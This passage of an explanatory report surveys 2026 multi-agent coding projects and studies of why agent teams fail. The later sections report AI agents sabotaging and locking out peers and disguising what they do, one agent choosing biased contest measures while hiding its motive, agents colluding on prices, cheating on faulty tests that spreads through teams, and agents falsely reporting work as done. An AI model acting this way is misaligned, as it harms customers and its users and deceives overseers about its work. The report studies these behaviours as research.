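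Cursor soon added instructions for building the browser. Willison (2026), in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, followed them and got a working browser window. It displayed Google's home page and his blog legibly and mostly correctly, with faults such as a huge plus sign beside a search button. He concluded from these faults that the agents hadn't simply wrapped an existing browser engine.

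The agents didn't write all of the browser's code themselves. They used an existing library called Taffy for part of the page layout, and R&D World also lists code from Mozilla's Servo engine. One agent brought in an existing JavaScript engine to avoid waiting for the agents that were writing a new one. Lin blamed his instructions, because he hadn't specified what the agents should build themselves. JavaScript, which most modern websites need, was still switched off when he demonstrated the browser.

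Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5% of systems the company sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a well-built system. The company sells the tool that produced this score, but the low score fits how the agents worked, since each worker saw only its own task.

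embedding-shapes also built a rival browser, with one person directing one agent. According to Willison (2026), in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*, it took three days and 20,000 lines of Rust, and it displayed web pages without any outside Rust libraries. The two browsers weren't equivalent, and this one had a person steering throughout. Still, a small browser needed far less code than the swarm had written, so the number of lines is a poor measure of what the swarm achieved.

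### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

A compiler translates source code into instructions that a processor can run. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* how sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. In two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of Rust for just under $20,000. Carlini used no orchestrator and gave the agents no way to message each other. Each agent ran in a loop that started a new session whenever the previous one ended, and in most cases the agent picked the next most obvious problem to work on.

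To claim a task, an agent adds a small text file, named after the task, to a shared folder in Git. If two agents try to add a file called "parse_if_statement" at about the same time, Git accepts the first and rejects the second, because the second agent's copy of the project is now out of date. When the rejected agent fetches the latest version, it finds that another agent has claimed the task and chooses a different one. The agent with the claim writes its code, merges in whatever the others have finished in the meantime, uploads the result and deletes its task file. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the agents could usually resolve them.

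Carlini's locks probably worked better than Cursor's because each covered only one task. An agent that forgot to delete its lock file would block only that task, whereas at Cursor every agent needed the same lock. Carlini's agents had no planner either, but they needed one less while hundreds of tests were failing, because each failing test was a ready-made task.

Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests. If they weren't nearly perfect, he wrote, Claude would solve the wrong problem. Because the agents would spend hours running tests, he included a fast option that ran a random 10% or 1% of them. Each agent had its own sample, which stayed the same between runs so that the agent could tell when it had broken something. On average, sixteen agents with 10% samples would together run about 81% of the tests (1 − 0.9¹⁶).

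Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that blocked such commits. Cursor had relaxed the same kind of check because it slowed down hundreds of agents, but the delay was apparently tolerable with Carlini's sixteen.

### Splitting up the Linux kernel

Once the compiler passed 99% of the tests, each agent worked on getting a different open-source program to compile. This stopped working when they reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, because compiling it was one enormous task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so the sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have.

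Carlini's solution used GCC, a long-established C compiler that handles the kernel correctly. A new test program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the selected files weren't the problem. If it failed, the agent could switch some of them back to GCC and test again, until it had narrowed down which files caused the failure.

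Suppose the kernel has 2,800 files, and 20 of them expose bugs in the new compiler. If every agent compiles all 2,800 with it, they all get stuck at the same place. If each agent instead uses it on a random 140 files, that selection will contain one of the 20 on average, usually a different one for each agent. The agent can find that file by halving the selection seven or eight times. This splits one shared task into 20 smaller ones. In practice, some files failed only in combination with another file, so finding those bugs took a further search for pairs.

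### How good was the compiler?

Carlini reported that the compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, as well as databases and the game Doom. It still needed GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors (the type in most PCs), because the code it generated for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and Linux allows only 32. The programs it compiled ran more slowly than those GCC compiled with all optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to remove several of these limitations, but new features and fixes kept breaking things that had worked.

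Outside testers found further problems. In harshanu.space's *CCC vs GCC* (2026), the compiler got through all 2,844 C files of an x86 kernel without an error, but the attempt to link them into one program failed with about 40,000 errors. It compiled the database SQLite correctly, but a benchmark that took 10 seconds with GCC's unoptimised version took over two hours. Nearly all of that time went on a single query, which was 158,000 times slower, while the rest of the benchmark was roughly ten times slower. (Slow machine code alone could hardly explain such a gap, so a bug may have made SQLite use a much worse search method for that query.)

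The more important question was whether the agents had written a general compiler or one that merely suited the tests. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, thought it had a competent textbook design. But he saw signs that it was too closely fitted to the tests, and doubted that it would work well beyond them.

Regehr (2026) tested this with two programs, written by his research group, that generate random C code. In earlier tests by others, the compiler had silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other. Regehr had OpenAI's Codex agent fix each bug he found. After only 11 fixes, tests on about 200,000 new programs from each generator revealed no more errors. The compiler's design was therefore general enough for the kind of C that these generators produce, although the bugs were basic ones that Regehr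 wouldn't expect in a serious compiler.

The project also took more human work than "sixteen autonomous agents" suggests. Carlini wrote none of the compiler, but he did much of a manager's work. One commenter in InfoQ's *Sixteen Claude Agents Built a C Compiler without Human Intervention... Almost* pointed out that an engineer had to keep redesigning the tests and find a way around the kernel problem.

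### Larger projects since the spring

In March, Gloeckle, Rammal and colleagues used agents to rewrite a graduate mathematics textbook in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof (*Automatic Textbook Formalization*, 2026). Like other software projects, a Lean project is a repository of files that depend on each other and have to compile together. Later in the year, agents translated Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the language Zig into Rust. Anthropic then had agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and repeated the project in November with a much larger team (Martin, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, 2026).

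| Project | Agents | Code | Time | Cost or output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor's browser (January) | About 2,000 at the peak | Over 1 million lines | A week | Trillions of tokens |
| C compiler (February) | 16 at a time | 100,000 lines | Two weeks | $20,000 |
| Mathematics textbook (March) | 30,000 in total | 130,000 lines | A week | About $100,000 |
| Bun (summer) | 64 at a time | 535,496 lines of Zig translated | Two days, before testing and repairs | About $165,000 |
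| Fermat's Last Theorem (September) | Dozens | 13 million lines | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (November) | 1,000 | About 1.9 million lines | 28.7 hours | 2 billion output tokens |

### Making work divisible

The theorems in a textbook build on each other, but an agent can use a theorem that nobody has proved yet, as long as it knows exactly what the theorem states. Gloeckle and colleagues therefore had "sketcher" agents write out the definitions and theorems of each chapter in Lean and leave the proofs blank. "Prover" agents could then fill in many proofs at once instead of working in order. If a statement turned out to be wrong, a prover could correct it or report it in a shared folder of open issues.

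An earlier version used one agent to set out all the statements and supervise a subagent for each proof. Because that lead agent had limited context, the system couldn't handle anything longer than a simple paper or book chapter. Moving the plan into shared files removed that limit.

Anthropic's first attempts at Fermat's Last Theorem failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project. The agents succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that records which statements depend on which others. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could ask which pieces were ready to work on. According to Anthropic, this record also made up for what the agents forgot about the project. Each statement and each proof had its own file, so agents rarely needed to edit the same one.

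The November team had no such platform and no researcher directing it. One lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers, which used an ordinary shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record what they had finished. They completed the proof about nine times as fast as the September team, with a third of the output tokens. However, Anthropic gave them a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the earlier proof, so much of the work was already divided. They also used a newer model. The run shows that a thousand agents can coordinate with general-purpose tools once a project has a good outline, but it is weaker evidence about whether they could have written the outline themselves.

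### Finding a good enough verifier

Lean checks proofs almost perfectly, but it can't check whether a Lean statement means the same as the theorem in the book. An agent could therefore prove an easier theorem by mistake and pass every check. Gloeckle and colleagues had two agents review each change, one for the mathematics and one for the quality of the code. They also tracked 340 chosen definitions and theorems, because agents could otherwise keep working on side issues.

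The Bun team had a test suite with a million assertions that didn't depend on the language Bun was written in. The team also used agents as hostile reviewers, and when it found an error, it changed the process that had produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand (Willison, 2026). Claude Code has used the new version since June, and hardly anyone noticed the change. Bun 1.4, the first stable release after the rewrite, followed in August (Willison, 2026). Anthropic owns Bun, and jarred (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he used an unreleased Claude model for much of the work, so an outside team might not have had the same results at the time.

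Several of the year's other large projects were translations too. GitHub translated the software that runs its Copilot agents into 800,000 lines of Rust. Toub (2026), in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, says this wouldn't have been affordable before agents. *Lessons from building Copilot Cowork* (Jaloza, 2026) describes how the Copilot Cowork team at Microsoft moved its software from Python to Rust while customers were using it. Translation suits agents partly because the old program shows what the new one should do.

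Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) explains why even this can be difficult. Customers' programs reach Claude through the Messages API. Agents wrote a first version of its core in Rust in about a week, but checking it was harder because customers relied on quirks that no test covered. Anthropic compared the new system with the old one, much as Carlini had used GCC, and teams of agents tracked down and fixed the differences.

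Cursor's next experiment was harder in this respect, because the agents had no existing program to copy. Lin's *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, published in July, described how agents rebuilt SQLite in Rust from its 835-page manual, without access to the original code, its tests or the internet. Cursor then graded the result on a test suite that the agents didn't know about, which contained millions of queries. The improved system passed 73% to 85% of the suite after four hours, depending on the models, and every version eventually passed 100%. So agents can sometimes manage without a ready-made verifier if the specification is thorough enough. SQLite is a favourable case, though, because its code is public and the models had probably seen it in training.

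### Merging often without getting stuck

The longer an agent works on its own copy, the more likely it is that someone else has changed the code it depends on. Merging often keeps the copies close together but can leave hundreds of agents waiting to merge. In the textbook project, the system queued each change and tested it before adding it to the main version. About 3,300 agents got their work accepted in a week, or about one every three minutes. Gloeckle and colleagues describe the queue as a bottleneck. By the time a change reached the front, it often no longer fitted the main version, and its agent had to repair it and queue again. The researchers suggest testing changes in batches and splitting a batch only when it fails.

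At their peak, Cursor's browser agents made a commit every 3.6 seconds, too fast to test the whole program after each one. That speed is a reason to tolerate some errors, but it also makes activity easy to mistake for progress. Cursor ran its old and new systems on the SQLite task with the same model, Grok 4.5. The old system made 68,000 commits in two hours, about 70 times as many as the new one. By the time Cursor paused it, it had run into more than 70,000 merge conflicts, 7,771 of them in a single file. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours.

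When two agents' changes conflict in Cursor's system, a neutral third agent merges them, because the original agents tended to overwrite the other's change or give up their own. Agents can also flag a file that has grown too large. The system then blocks further commits to it while another agent splits it into smaller files.

Agents that share a single copy of the code avoid merging, but they can disrupt each other's work. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the Bun team describes how, when many agents worked in the same folder, some used Git commands that reset all of it, including files other agents were working on. The team couldn't give every agent its own copy because the disk would have filled up. Instead, it banned those commands, along with anything slow, and divided the agents into four groups of sixteen, with each group sharing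 one copy.

Anthropic also hit hardware limits while preparing for the November proof. More than half of the runs with 100 agents on a shared machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power, so each of the thousand agents got its own small virtual machine.

### Someone responsible for the whole

Tests can't reveal every coordination failure. With Claude Fable 5 as planner and a cheaper model, Composer 2.5, as worker, both the old and the new Cursor systems eventually passed all the SQLite tests, but the old one needed 64,305 lines for the database engine and the new one 9,908. Much of the extra code in such runs comes from what Lin calls "split-brain design", in which two planners with no information about each other solve the same problem in different ways. The old system's run with Grok ended with 54 packages, three of them for SQL, the database query language. The new system's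 Grok run ended with nine packages.

Cursor now requires planners to make design decisions themselves and to divide the work so that each question is decided in only one branch. Agents record the decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision contains a reference to it that the compiler checks. If two planners still contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the references show which code has to change.

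A planner with this much responsibility needs to be capable, but its workers may not have to be. Using GPT-5.5 for everything cost $10,565, while using Opus 4.8 as planner and Composer 2.5 as worker cost $1,339, and both databases passed every test. In Kim and colleagues' tests of web research, however, strong subagents mattered more than a strong orchestrator. The tasks may explain the difference, since a planner can describe part of a database far more exactly than an unknown fact. The SQLite tests may also have been too easy to separate the models, as all of them reached 100%. Cursor didn't formally grade a single agent on the task, so the experiment doesn't show whether a team was necessary, and Zhang's comparisons give reason to be cautious about assuming it was.

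People are still partly responsible. The design of Lin's first browser could never have grown into a full browser, which he attributes to his specification. Agents follow a vague or mistaken instruction for as long as they run, and a large group can do so in many places at once. When he asked for "many tasks", planners produced only a few, but when he asked for 20 to 100, they planned much more ambitious work.

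Sometimes no person or agent can take responsibility for the whole project. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies a common situation in companies, where several programmers each give their own agent a different request. The agents change the same code, and the final version has to satisfy everyone. By default, each agent knows only its own programmer's request and may not know that the other agents exist.

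## Why do groups of agents fail?

Groups of agents can fail even when every member knows about the others and can message them. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) presents the first taxonomy of such failures, based on records of real runs. The study covered seven systems that were popular at the time, including ChatDev and MetaGPT, whose agents play managers, programmers and testers in a software company.

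For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, expert annotators read 150 records and developed a common set of labels covering 14 types of failure in three categories. The conference version reports their agreement as 0.88, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A language model then applied the labels to more than 1,600 records.

| Category | Types of failure |
|---|---|
| Specification and system design | Ignoring the task's requirements; ignoring the agent's own role; repeating finished steps; losing the history of the conversation; not knowing when to stop |
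| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting away from the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

A single agent working alone could make most of these mistakes, such as repeating a step, drifting from its task or skipping a test. The taxonomy therefore describes how multi-agent systems fail, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from using several agents.

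The systems also ran on models such as GPT-4o, so the frequencies are now mostly of historical interest. Cemri and colleagues redesigned one system without changing its model and raised its success rate by up to 15.6 percentage points. They concluded that better models alone wouldn't be enough. The experiment shows that design mattered, but a better model might have helped as much or more.

Later work has found some of the same problems. *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) used a model to judge each agent's steps, and found that fixed roles didn't keep agents working towards the overall goal. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a forecasting case in which agents criticised each other's estimates until a correct minority view disappeared. In another case, agents worked in sequence, and later ones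 gave a confident forecast without checking whether earlier ones had found any real evidence.

Failures like these are hard to count. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that failed runs often finish without an error message, and that language models used as judges can disagree about why a run failed.

### Two programmers with separate copies

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of the group more directly by giving the same work to one agent and to a pair. It has 652 tasks across 12 open-source libraries, and each task consists of two new features that can work together but usually affect the same code. Even the reference solutions for the two features conflicted in 77% of the tasks.

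Each agent in a pair sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code, but can message its partner at any time. When both finish, the harness merges their changes and runs the tests for both features. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, roughly half the rate of a single agent that built both features.

On 46 tasks that were easier than average, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of this decline probably has nothing to do with coordination, because a group has more chances to fail if each extra agent brings an extra feature. If agents succeeded independently, a 68.6% success rate for two would mean each succeeded about 83% of the time, so three would all succeed 57% of the time and four 47%. The actual rates were about 10 and 17 points lower.

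Letting agents message each other didn't significantly improve success, although they spent up to 20% of their steps doing so. It did reduce merge conflicts, which occurred in 29% of runs when an agent sent a plan in its first turn and 52% otherwise. According to Khatua and colleagues, messages helped agents coordinate where to edit but not what to build. In one run, two agents agreed exactly which lines each would change but never discussed which values their code should use, so their changes merged cleanly but the program failed.

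The researchers then read 50 failed runs by hand. In 42% of them, an agent had heard its partner's plan but worked as if the partner's code wouldn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised. One said it would add a check at certain lines and later reported it had finished, but the check was missing from the merged code. In the other 26%, the agents communicated poorly, such as by leaving a direct question unanswered.

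The partner couldn't have noticed the missing check, because neither agent could see the other's copy. This makes CooperBench harsher than most real projects. The agents that built Carlini's C compiler regularly fetched each other's finished work, so they could check it instead of trusting a report. CooperBench mainly tests whether agents can coordinate by talking. Its results come from models released in 2025.

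### Finding out whom to trust

A group can also waste its members' abilities. If those abilities differ, each agent has to find out who is good at what, which sometimes means asking a peer whose record is poor or short. Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* with an agent that had to pass each of 50 arithmetic questions to one of two peers. Peer A was right 60% of the time and peer B 50%. The agent didn't know these rates, but before each choice it saw how often it had asked each peer and how many answers had been correct.

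For comparison, the researchers used a standard rule called UCB, which gives each peer the score

m + √(ln t / n)

Here m is the peer's success rate so far, n is the number of times the agent has asked it, and t is the round number. The agent picks the peer with the higher score, which includes a larger bonus for peers it has asked less often. Suppose that by round 10 peer A has answered 1 of 3 questions correctly and peer B 4 of 7. Peer A scores 0.33 + 0.88 = 1.21 and peer B scores 0.57 + 0.57 = 1.14, so the agent asks A again despite its worse record.

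In 30 runs each, the language models Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 tended to choose one peer almost every time, often the worse one. GPT-5 explored somewhat more than the other two, but still much less than the rule they were compared with.

The remedy can be simple. With peers that were right 60% and 40% of the time, Qwen2.5-7B ended up relying on the less accurate one in 50% of runs. This fell to 23% when the prompt contained the formula, and to zero when a calculator worked out the scores and the model only had to read them. A harness could calculate the scores for any agent that hands out work.

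Choi and colleagues also put GPT-5 in a group with three small models and let the agents revise their answers to science questions after consulting a peer. GPT-5 chose to consult Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 rounds. Qwen was a reasonable first choice, though the researchers call it an arbitrary early favourite. Its initial answers were right about 35% of the time, compared with 28% for Llama and 10% for Mistral. GPT-5's mistake was to stop checking the other models, because the weaker ones could improve by consulting others.

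Groups of agents can fail because their members choose poorly when deciding whom to ask. In one test, ten copies of Qwen each held a different passage, and only two passages contained the answer. The passages were reassigned for every question, so no agent was worth asking every time. After five rounds, agents that chose their own partners gave exactly the right answer 22.6% of the time, compared with 27.3% for agents with random partners. Agents whose partners were chosen by a rule similar to UCB (upper confidence bound) scored 31.3%.

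### Bug hunters and game developers

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) covers a wider range of group behaviour with newer models. In one experiment that went well, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction, to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum where they could coordinate and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new.

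With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked independently, each searching an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. That is roughly 100,000 tokens per flaw for the group and 310,000 for the independent agents.

However, about half of the group's findings were outside the core directories, where Anthropic had told the independent agents to stay. Within those directories, the two methods used a comparable number of tokens per flaw. Much of the group's advantage therefore came from being free to search elsewhere, which independent agents could also have been allowed to do. The group did use that freedom well. Its members built their own tools, specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and were still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run. But they found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents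 found.

Anthropic tested groups of agents that, unlike the bug hunters, depended on each other's work. Groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a browser. Each group had a forum and a shared code repository. Some groups were told only to form teams, some were given a list of teams to form, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned the work. The organisation made little difference, and all the games were bad. They didn't run at a speed suited to people, their interfaces were baffling and they were very hard to learn.

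The models differed in how they worked together. In groups of 80, agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed 876 changes to the code and those running Opus 4.6 proposed 980, but few were merged into the game. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes merged, but mainly by avoiding each other's files.

Anthropic measured this as the share of code in an agent's files that other agents wrote. An agent that writes its files alone scores 0, and one that makes small additions to other agents' files scores close to 1. Only Sonnet 5 had both a fairly high score and a high rate of merged changes.

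This improves coordination, but not necessarily the game. Avoiding shared files can be sensible. Cursor's planners, for example, divided work so that tasks rarely overlapped. But avoiding shared files becomes a weakness when a feature affects several parts of a program and no single agent can build it in its own files.

### Everyone has the same idea

Copies of one model in similar situations tend to make similar choices, even when they have countless options. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Agents asked to write short fiction on any subject repeatedly chose the title "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When a group was free to build anything impressive, more than half of the agents started on a compiler or a program for rendering realistic images. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they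 could have warned each other.

A duplicate title does no harm, but the same habit can overload a shared resource. In another experiment, agents submitted jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. Each agent repeated its requests many times a second to get its own jobs through. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests.

Similarity also makes a large group less reliable than its size suggests. If the errors of n agents have correlation ρ with each other, their average estimate is only as reliable as that of

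n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent agents. With a correlation of 0.5, thirty agents are worth fewer than two.

Sometimes agents coordinate successfully but harm other people by doing so. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product. Each had the same costs and aimed to maximise its own profit. In theory, such sellers should undercut each other until almost no profit is left. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's public prices to the penny. Customers would have paid more as a result.

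### Facts that only one agent knows

Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates, Anna and Ben. All four know the same three points in Anna's favour, and each also knows one point in Ben's favour that the others don't. Anna looks better to each agent alone, but together they know four points for Ben and only three for Anna. The group chooses correctly only if its members share what they alone know and take each other's facts seriously. Psychologists call this a hidden profile, and groups of people often fail at it because they mostly discuss what everyone already knows.

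Anthropic gave groups of four agents such choices about hiring, investment and property, with 400 trials for each model. Groups running Mythos 5 chose the better option about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance, because the evidence that everyone shared pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

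Agents can also believe each other too readily. In a separate test, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using reports from four scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The agent wasn't told that a scout might lie, but the reports overlapped, so it could catch the liar by noticing when its claims contradicted the others'. At higher rates of lying, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

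Anthropic points out that these weaknesses call for opposite corrections. A more suspicious agent would catch more lies but would also dismiss a colleague who alone had a decisive fact. Mythos 5 still did best on both tests, so a model can improve on one without getting worse on the other. To do so, it has to judge whether each report fits the rest of the evidence, instead of becoming more or less trusting of everyone.

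### When instructions conflict

Anthropic also put three copies of a model on a task that they couldn't all complete. Each copy had to translate the same Python program into a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The experiment lasted four hours, with 120 runs per model. The agents noticed that someone kept undoing their work and quickly assumed it was deliberate. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage each other's work, lock each other out of the system and disguise their own activity.

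Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out, or never ended, while agents running Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of runs. In many successful runs, the agents worked out that the others were following different instructions, apologised, undid what they had done and asked for a person to decide.

The truces have their own problems. Mythos agents often locked the others out before they negotiated, and a more capable agent can do this faster. In several runs, Mythos 5 agents agreed to a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The Rust agent suggested measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour Rust, and noted in its reasoning that it had to avoid looking as if it was choosing them for that reason. The losers then gave up their users' instructions, which ended the conflict but meant that the agents had decided among themselves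 whose instructions to follow.

### How cheating spreads

Bad conduct can also spread from one agent to the rest of the group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked. Every agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. To stay honest, an agent had to either report the fault or hand in correct code and accept that it would fail that test. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass.

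Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams of 4 and 16, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing any of their teammates' work. The difference came from a sentence in the teams' instructions saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, not from being in a team. When Vaid gave that sentence to single agents, 30 of 68 cheated. When he removed it from the teams' instructions, 4 of 68 agents cheated.

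From the second round on, agents could see what their teammates had submitted and whether the system had accepted it. Of those who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents may have taken acceptance as permission, or they may have learned a method that worked. To separate these explanations, Vaid changed the label on the same piece of code. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so permission mattered, but most agents still used the method.

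Catching cheats therefore did not always keep other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too, although the cheat they saw was nearly always marked as rejected.

Warnings from honest teammates worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the system hadn't labelled the cheat, compared with 82% if it had already accepted it. In groups with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid recommends that systems accept work only after it has passed hidden tests. He suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would also help.

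The largest experiment placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbours and no work carried a label. Vaid planted one agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. On the first problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share of cheaters reached only 12%.

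On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, although each network again contained a planted cheater. The spread of cheating must therefore depend heavily on the problem, and the first problem's rates may not be typical. The tendency to cheat also didn't always last beyond the conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent continued with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

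### Which failures do better models fix?

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes groups that "fail incompetently", because their members are unreliable, from groups that "fail competently", because their members pursue their own goals effectively. Better models should reduce incompetent failures, and Anthropic's experiments mostly support this. Newer models merged more of their code and were better at noticing lies. They improved less evenly at pooling private facts, where one model was far ahead of the others.

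Failures that stem from competence may grow as agents become more capable. A better negotiator can keep prices high more easily, and a better programmer can lock out its rivals sooner. Anthropic concludes that coordination doesn't arise naturally from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent separately. Mythos 5 often made peace, but that doesn't necessarily contradict this conclusion, because newer models differ from older ones in training as well as ability, and Anthropic's experiments can't separate the effects of the two.

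*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (November 2026) found a similar gap between understanding and action. In conflicts and questions of safety, the leading models usually identified the problem but didn't resolve it. When a situation called for initiative or sharing information, models often didn't notice the problem.

Resistance to cheating doesn't follow ability in any simple way either. One accepted cheat raised the share of cheaters from 9% to 86% for the older GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. It clearly understood the problem, so its honesty wasn't due to a lack of skill. But other Claude models don't necessarily share this trait. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*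 (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that cheating passed between model families at very different rates. Claude Opus 4.7 adopted it often, while GPT-5.5 hardly ever did.

Similarity is the failure that better models seem least likely to fix, since thirty copies of a better model are still copies.

### From copies to mixed groups

All the agents in Anthropic's experiments were Claude models, usually copies of the same one. About 80% of Vaid's agents ran GPT-5.6 Luna. When agents share a model, experiments are easier to interpret because any difference between the agents must come from their situations. But groups outside the laboratory will often combine models from several companies.

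Groups made up of copies of Claude probably make more similar decisions than groups in real use will. Anthropic expects more variety there because the agents will have different histories and won't all be Claude. The difference may be smaller than Anthropic expects if developers train their models on similar data or if most customers choose the same model.

Other failures rarely appear when the agents are copies of the same model. When Choi and colleagues gave five copies of Qwen2.5-7B the same information, their rule for choosing partners raised accuracy only from 49.6% to 50.5%, because it made little difference whom an agent asked. An agent that never looks for the best partner would pass this test but fail in a mixed group. Misunderstandings may also be rarer among copies, which can probably read each other's shorthand.

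Mixing different models in a group could reduce cheating or increase it. Suppose each cheater leads R others to cheat on average. If a share s of the agents never copies a cheat, and these agents are spread evenly through the group, each cheater leads only R(1 − s) others to cheat, and cheating dies out once s exceeds 1 − 1/R. With R = 2, more than half of the agents have to resist. Adding honest models to a group of copies of one model could therefore stop the spread, but adding a few agents that cheat unprompted to an otherwise honest group would give the others examples to copy.

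Of these results, the truces are probably the least likely to carry over to other groups of agents. Three copies of Mythos 5 reason alike, so when one proposes a truce, the other two are likely to accept. Anthropic's definition of a truce requires every agent to agree, and two Mythos 5 agents might not get agreement from an Opus 4.6 agent. Anthropic didn't test that combination.

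## Can models be trained to work together?

When Anthropic's research system started 50 subagents for a simple question, the engineers added rules to its prompt about how many to use, but did not change the model. Similarly, in most teams of agents, a person chooses the roles and decides who reports to whom, and the prompt or the harness enforces these choices. The alternative is to train the model on tasks that suit a team, so that it learns when to delegate and what information to pass on.

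Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that training would replace most of the handwritten rules. It argued that as tasks get longer, the accuracy and time savings from parallel agents will become too valuable to give up, and agents that edit the same code or spreadsheet will have to coordinate. Handwritten rules suit this poorly because whoever writes a prompt has to guess in advance how many agents a task needs, and an agent that has seen the task can make a better choice. Step-by-step reasoning is a precedent, since people used to add "let's think step by step" to their prompts until developers trained models to reason without it.

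Training single models to reason is an encouraging but inexact precedent for training teams. Training can reward whatever led a single model to a correct answer, but in a team it is much harder to tell which agent deserves the reward. Epoch AI also conceded that teams cost more, and that nobody knows what fraction of tasks can be divided into parts that need little shared context.

In August 2025, Epoch AI wrote that it "wouldn't be surprised" if leading AI companies announced models trained to coordinate within a year or two. In January 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.5, which it had trained to direct subagents. That fits the forecast, although Epoch AI had mainly discussed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In May, the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) covered several commercial systems, and K2.5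 was the only one whose developer had disclosed such training. The other developers may have done similar training without disclosing it.

The larger prediction, that handwritten designs would fade away, hasn't come true so far. Cursor's engineers still designed the planners, workers and rules for settling conflicts in the system the company described in July.

### Why teams are harder to train

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and each attempt receives a score called the reward. The training software then makes the model more likely to repeat choices from high-scoring attempts and less likely to repeat those from low-scoring ones.

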